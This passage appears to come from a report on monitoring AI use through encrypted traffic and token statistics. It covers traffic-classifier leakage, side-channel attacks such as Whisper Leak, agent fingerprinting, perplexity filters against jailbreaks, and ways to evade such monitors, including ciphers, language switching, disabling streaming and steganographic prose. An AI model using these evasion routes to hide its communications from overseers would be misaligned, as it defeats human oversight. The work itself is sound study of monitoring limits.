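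It would be natural to conclude that researchers should always keep recordings together. The second dataset shows why that isn't enough. CESNET-QUIC22 contains four weeks of traffic from a national research network, with flows from many users to many servers in 18 categories. Here the neural network scored about the same however Sharma and colleagues divided the data, with one exception:

| What the training and test sets do not share | Macro-F1 |
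| --- | --- |
| Individual flows only (random split) | 0.781 |
| Recording days | 0.780 |
| Time periods (earlier flows for training) | 0.781 |
| Users | 0.779 |
| Servers | 0.588 |

In this dataset, the label depends closely on the server. A classifier given only the server's address scored 0.772 when the same servers could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.026 when they could not. Keeping each day's recordings together, the lesson from the first dataset, would have made no difference here.

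Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing the split on which every decision tree trained on a single identifier becomes useless. Their own strict split of the first dataset does not quite meet this standard, because a tree trained on the server address alone still scored 0.765, well above the neural network. The network never received the address, but the result suggests that the test set was easier than one with new servers would be.

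The split was too hard in another respect. Several applications had only one or two recordings, so some applications ended up entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Six of the 15 had no flows in the test set. All the flows from the game Roblox were in the test set, and the network had to recognize them as "metaverse" after training on only one other application with that label. The fall to 0.567 therefore reflects both new recordings and unfamiliar applications.

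Other researchers describe the same problem as *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for incidental reasons and fails elsewhere. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, distinguish three kinds of shortcut in traffic data:

- Identifiers that reveal the label because of how someone collected or labeled the data.
- Absolute values, such as timestamps, that mark a particular machine or session.
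- Low-level settings that reflect the network environment and happen to line up with the labels.

Researchers measured how strongly each packet field correlates with the label in 19 public datasets, without training a classifier. A high correlation is only a reason to look closer, since a real difference between applications would also produce one.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, tested one shortcut by varying the share of senders' addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. Raising that share from zero to 100% increased accuracy by 32 to 33 percentage points. After they removed addresses and other identifiers from the packets, the gain was about 8 points. Hiding identifiers therefore reduces the advantage of having seen the same machines before, but does not remove it.

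They also tested two recent neural models, YaTC and NetMamba, on flows from machines that had started no connection in the training data. On a dataset of activities with and without a VPN, the models' macro-F1 scores fell from 78% and 73% to about 23%. On a malware dataset, macro-F1 fell from 99% to 75%.

Some tests for shortcuts exaggerate how much a model relies on them. If researchers blank out a field only in the test data, the model may fail because its training data had no blanks. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a neural network's accuracy fell from 94% to 50% when the test data lacked port and sequence numbers. After retraining without those fields, it reached 91%. Yu and colleagues found a similar recovery for YaTC and NetMamba, but not for an older model, ET-BERT, which remained 47 points worse on one dataset. Even a full recovery does not prove that a model has stopped using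 shortcuts, because it may have learned different ones.

The datasets have two further faults. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) examined 12 datasets and found that over half of the samples in most of them were duplicates, with identical packet sequences. Copies of the same flow often appeared in both training and test data.

Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) surveyed encrypted traffic classifiers that work on the raw bytes of packets. They found that researchers had tested most of them on old datasets that were partly unencrypted. Under TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, an encrypted message reveals only its length, so a classifier that relied on byte patterns in the old data would find no such patterns in modern connections.

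The same faults affect the detection of criminal activity, which is closer to an overseer's task than recognizing games. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) covers the hidden channels criminals use to control infected computers. It reports that many studies of encrypted traffic split individual flows at random, so flows from one recording can appear in both the training and test sets.

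### Labels copied from a whole session

A perfect split does not help if the labels are wrong or do not mean what the researcher thinks. Huang and Yang (2026), in another *SoK*, traced where the labels in 14 widely used datasets came from. In six of them, someone had run an application or visited a site, recorded all the traffic and given every flow the same label. A recording of a video call made this way also contains address lookups, failed connections and background traffic from the operating system, all labeled "video call".

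Such flows look alike whatever the user was doing. When two flows are identical in every recorded feature but have different labels, no classifier restricted to those features can get both right. Huang and Yang use this to calculate the best possible *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the recall for each label. They group identical flows together. If *n*(*k*,*c*) is the number of flows in group *k* with label *c*, *n*(*c*) the total with that label and *C* the number of labels, then

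maximum balanced accuracy = (1/*C*) × the sum over all groups *k* of the largest *n*(*k*,*c*)/*n*(*c*)

In the earlier example, where a provider recorded only the length of conversations, each length accounts for a share of the harmless conversations and a share of the harmful ones. The larger of the two shares is 50% for short, 40% for medium and 40% for long. These add up to 130%, and dividing by two labels gives a maximum of 65%. With two labels, the formula always equals (1 + total variation distance)/2, so it restates the earlier ceiling on recall minus false-positive rate.

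The maximum score a classifier could reach from the stated features ranged from 0.56 to 0.76 on the public datasets that copied labels from a whole session. It was about 0.90 or higher on those that based labels on evidence about each connection. A published score above the maximum must have come from something other than the stated features. The maximum is also a high estimate, because it counts any flow with a unique pattern as one that a classifier could get right.

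These figures apply only to the features that Huang and Yang chose: the protocol, the number of packets, and the sizes and directions of the first 20 packets. They left out timing, which might separate some flows that are identical on those features. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so the gap between the two groups isn't entirely due to labeling.

To isolate the effect of labeling, Huang and Yang labeled one dataset of 123,000 connections twice, first with the site the user meant to visit and then with the server each connection reached. They looked at the 73,373 connections that went to a server other than the intended site's, for example to load an advertisement. With labels copied from the intended site, 11.4% of these flows were identical to a flow with a different label, compared with 0.5% when each flow was labeled by its own server. The flows were the same, so labeling caused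 the difference. But the maximum balanced accuracy on this dataset rose only from 0.967 to 0.998. The experiment therefore shows that copied labels create conflicts, but not that they account for maximums as low as 0.56.

Overly strict labeling may instead lead a benchmark to understate how well an eavesdropper who records everything would do. Some dataset builders keep only connections with a readable server name. Huang and Yang recorded 888 automated visits to 31 sites and found that only 25% of the connections had one. When they let a classifier also use the connections that this rule would discard, its accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.65.

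Researchers who reuse a dataset can also misread its labels. Huang and Yang compared what 14 datasets recorded with what later papers took the labels to mean, and found a mismatch in 8 of 23 cases. One later paper used a collection of ordinary web browsing as the "unknown" class for a detector of malicious traffic, although the collection contained nothing malicious.

### A worked case: data theft over I2P

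In *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks*, Muntaka, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) tried to tell harmful from legitimate use when both are encrypted, as an overseer of AI systems would like to do. I2P, the Invisible Internet Project, is an anonymity network like Tor. Whistleblowers and people avoiding censorship use it, and someone smuggling files out of a company may too.

Their system has two stages. The first picks out I2P connections from ordinary traffic, and the second decides whether an I2P connection is "exfiltration" (data theft) or legitimate. The second stage was 91% accurate and had 93% recall. On 3,712 test flows, its results were:

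| | "Exfiltration" | Web browsing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 2,339 | 150 | 2,489 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 1,043 | 1,223 |
| Total | 2,519 | 1,193 | 3,712 |

The detector flagged 150 of 1,193 browsing sessions, a false-positive rate of 12.6%. Precision was still 94% by these counts (the paper gives 92%), because 68% of the test flows were "exfiltration". No real network is likely to have so much of it. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would depend on the base rate as follows:

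| Share of I2P sessions that are exfiltration | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 68% (the test set) | 94% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

The share of a typical company's I2P traffic that is theft is unknown, but 1% is a more realistic assumption than 68%. At 1%, the detector would flag 93 of the 100 thefts in 10,000 sessions, along with about 1,245 legitimate sessions.

Muntaka and colleagues consider the false-positive rate acceptable because the second stage examines only the small share of traffic that the first stage identifies as I2P. This does limit the number of alarms, though a company with ten I2P sessions a week could investigate all of them without a second stage. Examining less traffic does not change the share of alarms that are false, which matters more to the people who set them off.

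The labels are a more serious problem, because the dataset contains no known thefts. Muntaka and colleagues counted every file transfer and every use of peer-to-peer sharing as exfiltration, counted all web browsing as legitimate, and left out email and chat. Their detector recognizes file transfers, but nothing in its training separates lawful transfers from theft. If an employee used I2P to send a file for a lawful reason, the detector would presumably raise an alarm about 93% of the time. The figures in the table are therefore optimistic for any network where people transfer files legitimately.

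The 12.6% may be too low even for browsing. The data came from controlled experiments, and Muntaka and colleagues split it at random, the method that greatly inflated scores on 5G Traffic. Nobody has tested the detector on a separate network.

The first stage did much better. It wrongly identified 2 of 32,318 ordinary flows as I2P and missed 14 of 4,592 I2P flows. At these error rates, its precision would be above 99% on a network where 1% of flows were I2P, although a random split may have inflated this stage's results as well. I2P builds and maintains connections differently from ordinary traffic, so it leaves distinctive traces whatever the user is doing, whereas theft need not differ from a legitimate transfer in any way that metadata records.

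### What holds up under strict tests

Encrypted traffic does reveal a lot, and some of the audits' most dramatic figures understate how much. On the strict split of 5G Traffic, Sharma and colleagues scored 0.849 at identifying the type of service, using decision trees and 13 simple statistics of each flow. The neural network scored 0.567 on the same split, so the metadata contained information that the network didn't use.

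Their explanation is that services like video streaming and games differ mainly in how much data they transfer, which the totals measure directly. To check this, they changed the labels from types of service to individual applications. The score for trees with 13 statistics fell to 0.604, while trees that used the first 20 packet sizes scored 0.694, almost the same as before.

Simple models also did well on CESNET-QUIC22. When the training and test data came from different recording days, trees using the first 20 packet sizes scored 0.790 after about three seconds of training, while the neural network scored 0.780 after about a thousand seconds. Sharma and colleagues stopped training their networks early and did not test the largest models, so this does not show that trees are always better. Researchers should still try trees first because they train so quickly.

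Jerabek and colleagues found that an even simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar flow in the training data, matched or beat complex models. Part of that success probably comes from the duplicates, since this method benefits most when the test set contains copies of training flows.

Other results remain valid too. A score of 0.588 on servers that never appeared in training is far above the 0.006 that Sharma and colleagues got by always guessing the most common category. The malware classifiers that Yu and colleagues tested still scored about 75% on unfamiliar machines. Website fingerprinting works for a short list of known pages when the attacker can train under the right conditions. In general, classifiers work best when the target is specific and technically distinctive, and worst when it is defined by purpose.

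Hiding these signals effectively takes a lot of extra bandwidth. Sharma and colleagues simulated several defenses for users. Adding random padding, inserting dummy packets or rounding sizes to multiples of 128 bytes used 8% to 17% more bandwidth and hardly affected the classifier. Only padding every packet to the maximum size or sending at a constant rate affected it substantially, and both required 2.28 times the bandwidth. Tor's newer practice of splitting traffic between two routes helps against a hostile first relay, which then sees only part of the traffic. In that situation, Shadbeh and colleagues measured 52% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but recall rose to 88% if the relay was fast enough to attract most of the traffic.

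### Designing a test for an AI service

Suppose an AI provider wants to detect requests to write malware without reading their content. Its security staff generate harmful examples by running scripts from a few test accounts, and take harmless examples from customers. This repeats the design of 5G Traffic. The scripted requests will have their own timing and typical lengths, so if the data is split randomly into training and test sets, a detector will score well by recognizing the scripts.

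The provider can run the single-identifier test on its own logs, using the account, the date, the model version and the software that sent the request. If any of these alone predicts which conversations are harmful, the training and test sets should not share its values. For a detector of criminal groups, that would mean testing on groups absent from training, because the next group will also be new.

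Copying an account's label to every conversation in it trains a detector that judges single conversations to flag ordinary use, and lowers the best accuracy the detector can achieve. For example, a provider that bans an account for one dangerous request might label everything the account sent as harmful, including its questions about recipes. Such labels are fine for a detector that judges whole accounts.

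A provider could estimate its detector's false-positive rate without reading many harmless conversations by adapting a method from Shadbeh and colleagues. They counted alarms on real traffic without knowing where it went, reasoning that almost none of it could involve the monitored pages. A provider could likewise run its detector on unread conversations. If only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the share flagged is close to the false-positive rate. This method stops working when the detector is very good. At the 0.009% false-positive rate that a provider would need for 50% precision, half of the flags would be correct, and someone would have to read the flagged conversations to tell which ones.

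The number of test cases also limits what a provider can claim. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless cases, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. To support a claim of 0.009%, the provider would need about 33,000 cases with no false alarms. The I2P study had 1,193 browsing sessions, so even a flawless result would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.25%. Conversations from the same account are not independent, so the provider should count accounts, not conversations.

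A detector also needs a way to handle activity unlike anything in its training data. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on some applications and then tested it on others. With thresholds set to accept 95% of flows from the known applications, a common rule based on the classifier's confidence also accepted 56% of the unfamiliar flows as familiar. Rules based on distance from known examples accepted 33% to 36%. For an overseer, such errors would include mistaking new harmless uses for a known kind of abuse.

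Finally, a classifier's test results can go out of date, because AI companies change their models often and a new model may write longer answers or produce them faster. Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one of their datasets was no better than guessing on the other, even for the three categories the datasets shared. Five labeled flows per category raised macro-F1 from 0.25 to 0.68 in one direction, but only from 0.29 to 0.42 in the other. If a few new examples were enough, a provider could recalibrate its detector with little effort after each change, but someone would still have to label them, which for harmful conversations usually means reading them.

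## Inferring the subject of AI conversations from packet sizes and timing

Most chatbots *stream* their answers, which means the server sends each token as soon as the model produces it. Anyone recording the encrypted packets sees a long series of small messages, each with its own size and time. Since 2024, several research groups have shown that these sizes and times often reveal what a conversation is about. They studied this as an attack on users' privacy, but an overseer who cannot read the text could use the same signals.

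### Why streamed answers leak

With the ciphers that web traffic normally uses,

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to work out the length of every token in an answer. One of their examples is "I have an itchy rash". If a service adds 100 bytes to each token, the packets for these five words are 101, 105, 103, 106 and 105 bytes long, because each token after the first includes the space before the word. If a service resends the whole answer so far with every new token, as some do, the observer subtracts each packet's size from the next one's.

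Many different texts can have the same lengths. For example, there are almost 800,000 ways to complete "She has a … and a …" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. Weiss and colleagues trained language models to reconstruct text from lengths one sentence at a time, using the previous sentence as context. The models learned the chatbot's style from sample answers. They accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

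Timing can reveal the subject of a conversation even when token lengths are hidden. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) exploited methods that make models faster on easy text. In one such method, *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts, while difficult text arrives slowly. On open-source systems, they could tell topics such as medical advice and coding apart with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

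*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, a study of speculative decoding, describes an attack that identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Its accuracy was over 75% when the model's answers varied little. When they varied more, accuracy ranged from 24% to almost 100%, depending on the decoding method. Schneier on Security reproduces the study's abstract in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026).

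Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found in 2024 that the total number of tokens in an answer can depend on sensitive facts about the request, such as the target language of a translation. Response time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so an observer can estimate the count by timing the response.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing are enough to distinguish one sensitive topic from general conversation. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added extra spaces at random to make every query unique, so that a provider could not reuse a stored answer.

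They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded traffic:

- LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before.
- An LSTM, a neural network that processes a series step by step.
- A version of BERT, a small language model, for which they converted sizes and times into artificial "words".

Each classifier used packet sizes, timing or both. McDonald and Bar Or kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training, which guards against the leakage between training and test data that inflated many scores in traffic classification.

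The paper measures performance by *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The paper reports scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its results list only 13 at 98% or more and 17 at 97.1% or more. Of the models' best scores, the lowest was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Packet sizes revealed more than timing for most models. The LSTM's median score over the 28 models was about 97% with sizes alone and 71% with timing alone. Timing was at least as informative as size for Google's Gemini models, which sent many tokens in each message, obscuring the lengths of individual tokens.

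The same model could also leak more when one company hosted it than when another did. The attack scored 98.6% on GPT-4o mini when OpenAI hosted the model and 93.4% when Microsoft did.

These scores come from a test set in which the target topic was common. Twenty phrasings sent 100 times each make 2,000 target conversations, probably against a little over 2,300 unrelated ones. A detector that guesses would score about 46% on such a set. In real traffic the topic would be far rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations per target conversation:

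| Model | Tokens per message (estimate) | Best AUPRC | Projected precision at 20% recall | Projected precision at 50% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
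| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Projected precision was 100% at 20% recall for 17 models, and at 50% recall for eight of them. Microsoft, where both researchers worked, wrote on its security blog that an eavesdropper could flag conversations on a chosen topic with no false alarms.

### Testing the claim of 100% precision

If this were right, a detector that cannot read the content would have solved the base-rate problem for at least one topic. But McDonald and Bar Or's full results suggest that the test was too small to show this, because every projected precision is either exactly 100% or at most 10.5%.

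The paper does not state how many unrelated conversations were in each test set, but the projections reveal it. The calculation that follows is not McDonald and Bar Or's. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target, Bayes' formula for recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* becomes

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*)

If a classifier raises one false alarm among *n* unrelated conversations, its false-positive rate *f* is 1/*n*. At 50% recall, a precision of 10.5% then requires *n* to be about 2,343, a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions. Three false alarms in 2,343 would give a precision of 3.8%, which also appears in the results.

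A projected precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm would have reduced the projected precision at 20% recall to 4.5%.

When a test finds zero errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Here, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.13%, which would produce about 13 false alarms among 10,000 unrelated conversations. With one target conversation alongside them and a 20% chance of flagging it, the true precision could be as low as 1.5%. For the eight models that kept 100% precision at 50% recall, it could be as low as 3.8%.

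These projections are worst cases. If every model had a false-positive rate of 0.13%, only about one in 20 would pass such a test without a false alarm, but 17 of 28 did, so some of the rates are probably much lower. However, the 28 tests used the same questions, so they are not independent, and the projections use only the best classifier for each model. For any given model, the data are consistent with a precision of a few percent or of nearly 100%.

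A convincing test would have to be much larger. To show at least 50% precision at 20% recall, a classifier would have to be tested on about 150,000 unrelated conversations without raising a false alarm. Showing at least 90% precision at the same recall would take about 1.35 million.

McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projections extrapolate from their test set to a much more extreme imbalance and should be read conservatively. Microsoft's blog post also describes the projections as limited by the volume and diversity of the data. Neither source quantifies the uncertainty.

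The choice of unrelated questions is a second weakness, and more test cases would not fix it. Random Quora questions are about topics such as rainbows, coding bootcamps and performance reviews, and hardly any are likely to be about whether another financial practice is illegal. A classifier could do well by recognizing the packet sizes and timing typical of a short legal answer, but it would then also flag questions about tax evasion or insider trading. Whisper Leak has no test comparable to that of Abbasi and colleagues, who found that harmless sessions chosen to resemble attacks roughly tripled their detector's false-positive rate.

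The attack could also improve. In an extended experiment with 121,111 conversations, all three classifiers got better as the training data grew. McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions, whereas an eavesdropper might see a long conversation or many conversations from the same user. But real networks are noisier than their setup.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect:

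| Countermeasure | What the provider does | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Sends fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The seemingly small reductions matter more when the target is rare. Microsoft's unprotected version of GPT-4o mini had an AUPRC of 93.4% but a projected precision of only 1.5% at 20% recall. That precision corresponds to about three false alarms in the test set instead of none. McDonald and Bar Or therefore judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though not from better ones.

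Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested, and sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Yet the attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time, and only 77.5% against Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent tokens one by one. Something other than batching evidently matters, but the paper does not establish what it is.

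Packet injection keeps the text streaming smoothly but doubles or triples the traffic. Its benefit varied widely between models. When the attack used only packet sizes, injection cut its AUPRC from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but made no difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before any fixes were made. OpenAI and xAI added protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

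A provider's fix does not necessarily protect the user. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the big vendors' own chat websites, which combine padding with batching. Many other companies build chatbots on a vendor's model. Even if the vendor pads or batches what it sends them, their own software often forwards the answer to the user one token at a time, so an observer near the user can again read off the token lengths.

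For the other six arrangements, Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish between ten medical topics or ten legal topics. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 98%, compared with 10% for guessing. With GPT-4o, the number of tokens in each group gave the classifier no useful information, but their combined length allowed 73% accuracy on medical topics and 81% on legal ones. These were closed-world tests, with questions built from structured data and every conversation on one of the ten topics. They show that topics leave different traces, but they did not measure false alarms among ordinary conversations.

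### Prompt categories in a 2026 benchmark

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) came closer to what an overseer would want in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, because one of their six prompt categories was adversarial requests. The others were summarization, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning and technical explanation. They sent ten prompts from each category 100 times to each of ten open models on their own server, and tested each classifier on prompts left out of its training data.

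Request length was a shortcut for identifying a conversation's category. Typical requests ranged from 78 bytes in one category to 1,388 in another, and a classifier given only the requests was 52% accurate, compared with 17% for guessing. Because anyone can lengthen a prompt without changing its meaning, Pouryousef and colleagues removed the requests and used only the traffic of the answers. Accuracy was then 67%, slightly higher than with all the traffic.

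The classifier detected adversarial requests with 71% recall and 66% precision in a test where a sixth of conversations were adversarial. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, about 9% of flags would be correct if 1 in 100 conversations were adversarial, and about 0.1% if 1 in 10,000 were.

Even this may overstate the value to an overseer. If the models refused many of the adversarial requests, the classifier may have partly learned to detect refusals. An overseer cares more about the requests that the models answered, and those answers could look like any other technical explanation.

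Pouryousef and colleagues could also tell which of the ten models had produced an answer, with about 96% accuracy on unseen prompts. An observer who has trained a separate topic classifier for each model, as in Whisper Leak, can use this to choose which one to apply.

### Traffic from AI agents

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they do more than generate text. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between users and agents built for particular purposes. An agent that generates an image sends some text, pauses, then sends a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary. Their classifier, AgentPrint, distinguished five such types of behavior with 94% accuracy.

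AgentPrint also identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with a macro-F1 of 0.866. When the traffic also included agents it had not seen in training, the median F1 for the known agents was still above 0.80. The researchers could make a fair guess at a person's line of work from the agents that person used over time.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested agents under favorable conditions, using prompts designed to trigger each agent's special functions. They did this because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question looks much like any chatbot. Identifying the agent may reveal the subject of a conversation if the agent has a single purpose, such as diagnosing diseases, but reveals little if it is a general-purpose assistant.

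Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents doing tasks such as bargaining, fixing bugs or analyzing contracts. A classifier given only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with 85% to 86% balanced accuracy. Without size information, its accuracy was still 54% to 59%, because the order and timing of the work also differ between tasks. When the classifier had traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 67% to 78%.

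The fingerprints depended on how the team of agents was organized. In some teams a central planner coordinated the work, and in others all the agents talked to one another directly. A classifier was 83% accurate when tested on the arrangement it was trained on, but only 52% accurate on the other. Users can reorganize their agents at any time, so an overseer would have to keep retraining the classifier.

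When an agent browses the web, an observer can see which sites it visits, and these reveal much more than packet sizes do. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied research agents that run on a user's own computer and visit 70 to 140 domains in quick succession for each question. They trained a language model to guess the question from the domains and the timing of the visits. By their measure of similarity, the model recovered over 73% of the content of users' prompts, and the attack still worked with 40% of the visits hidden.

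Adding decoy searches or steering the agent toward general-purpose sites made the attack 29% less effective on average. When an agent looks up clinics and support forums on reproductive health, those lookups almost reveal the subject outright, so they are much stronger evidence than a series of packet sizes. Only an observer on the agent's side of the network, or a provider that does the browsing for the user, can see them.

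### When the observer is an overseer

An overseer on the network, such as an employer, sees the same traffic as an eavesdropper, so padding blocks both equally. Microsoft advises people who worry about Whisper Leak to turn off streaming, so that the whole answer arrives at once, or to use a VPN. Users with something to hide can do the same to avoid an overseer's monitoring.

The provider is in a much better position, because neither padding nor turning off streaming affects what it can log. But a user can still change the answer itself by asking for it in another language, as a table or in cipher. A classifier trained on ordinary English answers would then receive unfamiliar sequences. In a similar test by Pouryousef and colleagues, adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy at identifying the model from 93% to 70%. None of these experiments involved users who were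 trying to avoid detection, as the people an overseer most wants to find often are.

Missed conversations and false alarms have different consequences for an eavesdropper and an overseer. An eavesdropper looking for a few dissidents can accept 20% recall and ignore most of the traffic. An overseer with the same recall misses most of the harmful conversations, and every false alarm affects a customer or an employee who did nothing wrong.

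*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes these difficulties for a company that wants to find unapproved AI agents on its staff's computers. An approved application and an unapproved script that call the same AI provider look the same on the network. Traffic analysis could in principle tell agents apart, but the company would have to train a model for each agent and provider. It would get only a probability, with no link to a particular program or user. Inferring topics would also bring the company close to reading content it should not read.

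A detector that uses only behavior can't distinguish an agent from an automation script that behaves in exactly the same way, just as two conversations with identical logs can't be told apart from those logs. The paper acknowledges that real agents and scripts differ somewhat, and that the rhythm of a streamed answer is one of the features that could separate them. Its detector also uses identity, looking for a program that both contacts a known AI service and runs commands. This works because the address a program contacts largely establishes whether it is an AI agent, but an address doesn't show whether a conversation is harmful.

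### A topic is not a harmful act

The 100 questions that Whisper Leak tried to detect are all innocent questions about whether money laundering is illegal, and none is a request for help with it. People ask about this because they are students, bank employees or novelists, or because they have just watched a film about it. A classifier that flags all 100 questions is a perfect detector of the topic, but it would be wrong nearly every time if it were used to detect crime.

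Suppose that 1 in 500 people who ask about money laundering is laundering money. Even traffic analysis that always identified the topic correctly would have a precision of only 0.2% for detecting the crime. It would also miss launderers who never mention the subject. They might ask how to set up a company abroad or write an invoice for consulting work, and the answers would look like ordinary business advice.

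Knowing the topic can still narrow a search, since 1 in 500 is far higher than the share of launderers among all users. The overseer then needs other evidence to identify the launderer among the 500. An agent's traffic can also reveal some of its acts, such as running code or searching the web. But AgentPrint's 94% accuracy is for recognizing the kind of activity, not its purpose.

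## Length, reasoning effort and token statistics as warning signs

Unlike an eavesdropper on the network, a provider has exact token counts and the probability the model gave each token, even when the text is in cipher.

### What letter counts reveal about a cipher

*Entropy* measures how hard it is to predict the next symbol from a source. If symbol *i* has probability *p*(*i*), then

entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*)

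in bits, summed over all symbols. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely symbols that would be just as hard to predict. Twenty-six equally common letters have an entropy of 4.70 bits and a perplexity of 26. The letters of English have about 4.2 bits and a perplexity of about 18, because some letters are much more common than others.

A text's perplexity under a language model also depends on word order. It is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token in the text, given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8.

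Codebreakers use a related number, the *index of coincidence*, which is the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. If letter *i* occurs *n*(*i*) times in a text of *N* letters, then

index of coincidence = Σ *n*(*i*)(*n*(*i*) − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

It is about 0.066 for English and 0.038, or 1/26, for random letters.

For example, "The sun rises in the east" has 20 letters. E and s occur four times each, t three times, h, i and n twice each, and the rest once. The index is (12 + 12 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 2)/(20 × 19) = 36/380, or about 0.095. A Caesar cipher that shifts every letter three places turns the sentence into "Wkh vxq ulvhv lq wkh hdvw". H and v now occur four times each and w three times, so the index is still 36/380 and the entropy of the letters is still 2.98 bits. Any cipher that consistently swaps one letter for another leaves both measures unchanged, because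 the same counts are just assigned to different letters.

Twenty letters are too few for a reliable index, which is why this one is so far above 0.066. For 100 random letters, the standard deviation of the index is about 0.003, so a value near 0.066 would be very unlikely by chance.

Readable English has an index of 0.066 too, so an overseer needs both the index and a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model. If the index is typical of English but the model assigns the text very low probability, the text is probably concealed English. The test doesn't show what the text means. A bomb recipe and the clues for a child's treasure hunt would have similar indexes if they were encrypted with the same cipher.

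These tests cannot detect a message hidden in fluent prose. They measure how far a text departs from normal writing, but the message is encoded in the writer's choice among several normal wordings, each with ordinary letter counts and low perplexity. In the extreme case covered by Cachin's bound, where the text matches ordinary writing exactly, no statistical test of the wording can do better than guessing.

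### Perplexity filters

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter meant to stop *jailbreaks* by blocking high-perplexity prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. One kind adds a string of gibberish, found by an optimization program, to a harmful request. The filter caught all of these strings, but it let through every harmful request in plain English and flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. If 1 request in 10,000 were such an attack, only about 0.1% of the filter's flags would be correct.

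*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varied so much from text to text that any threshold would produce many false alarms or many misses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar problems with instructions planted in emails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so customers who send many of these could set off many false alarms.

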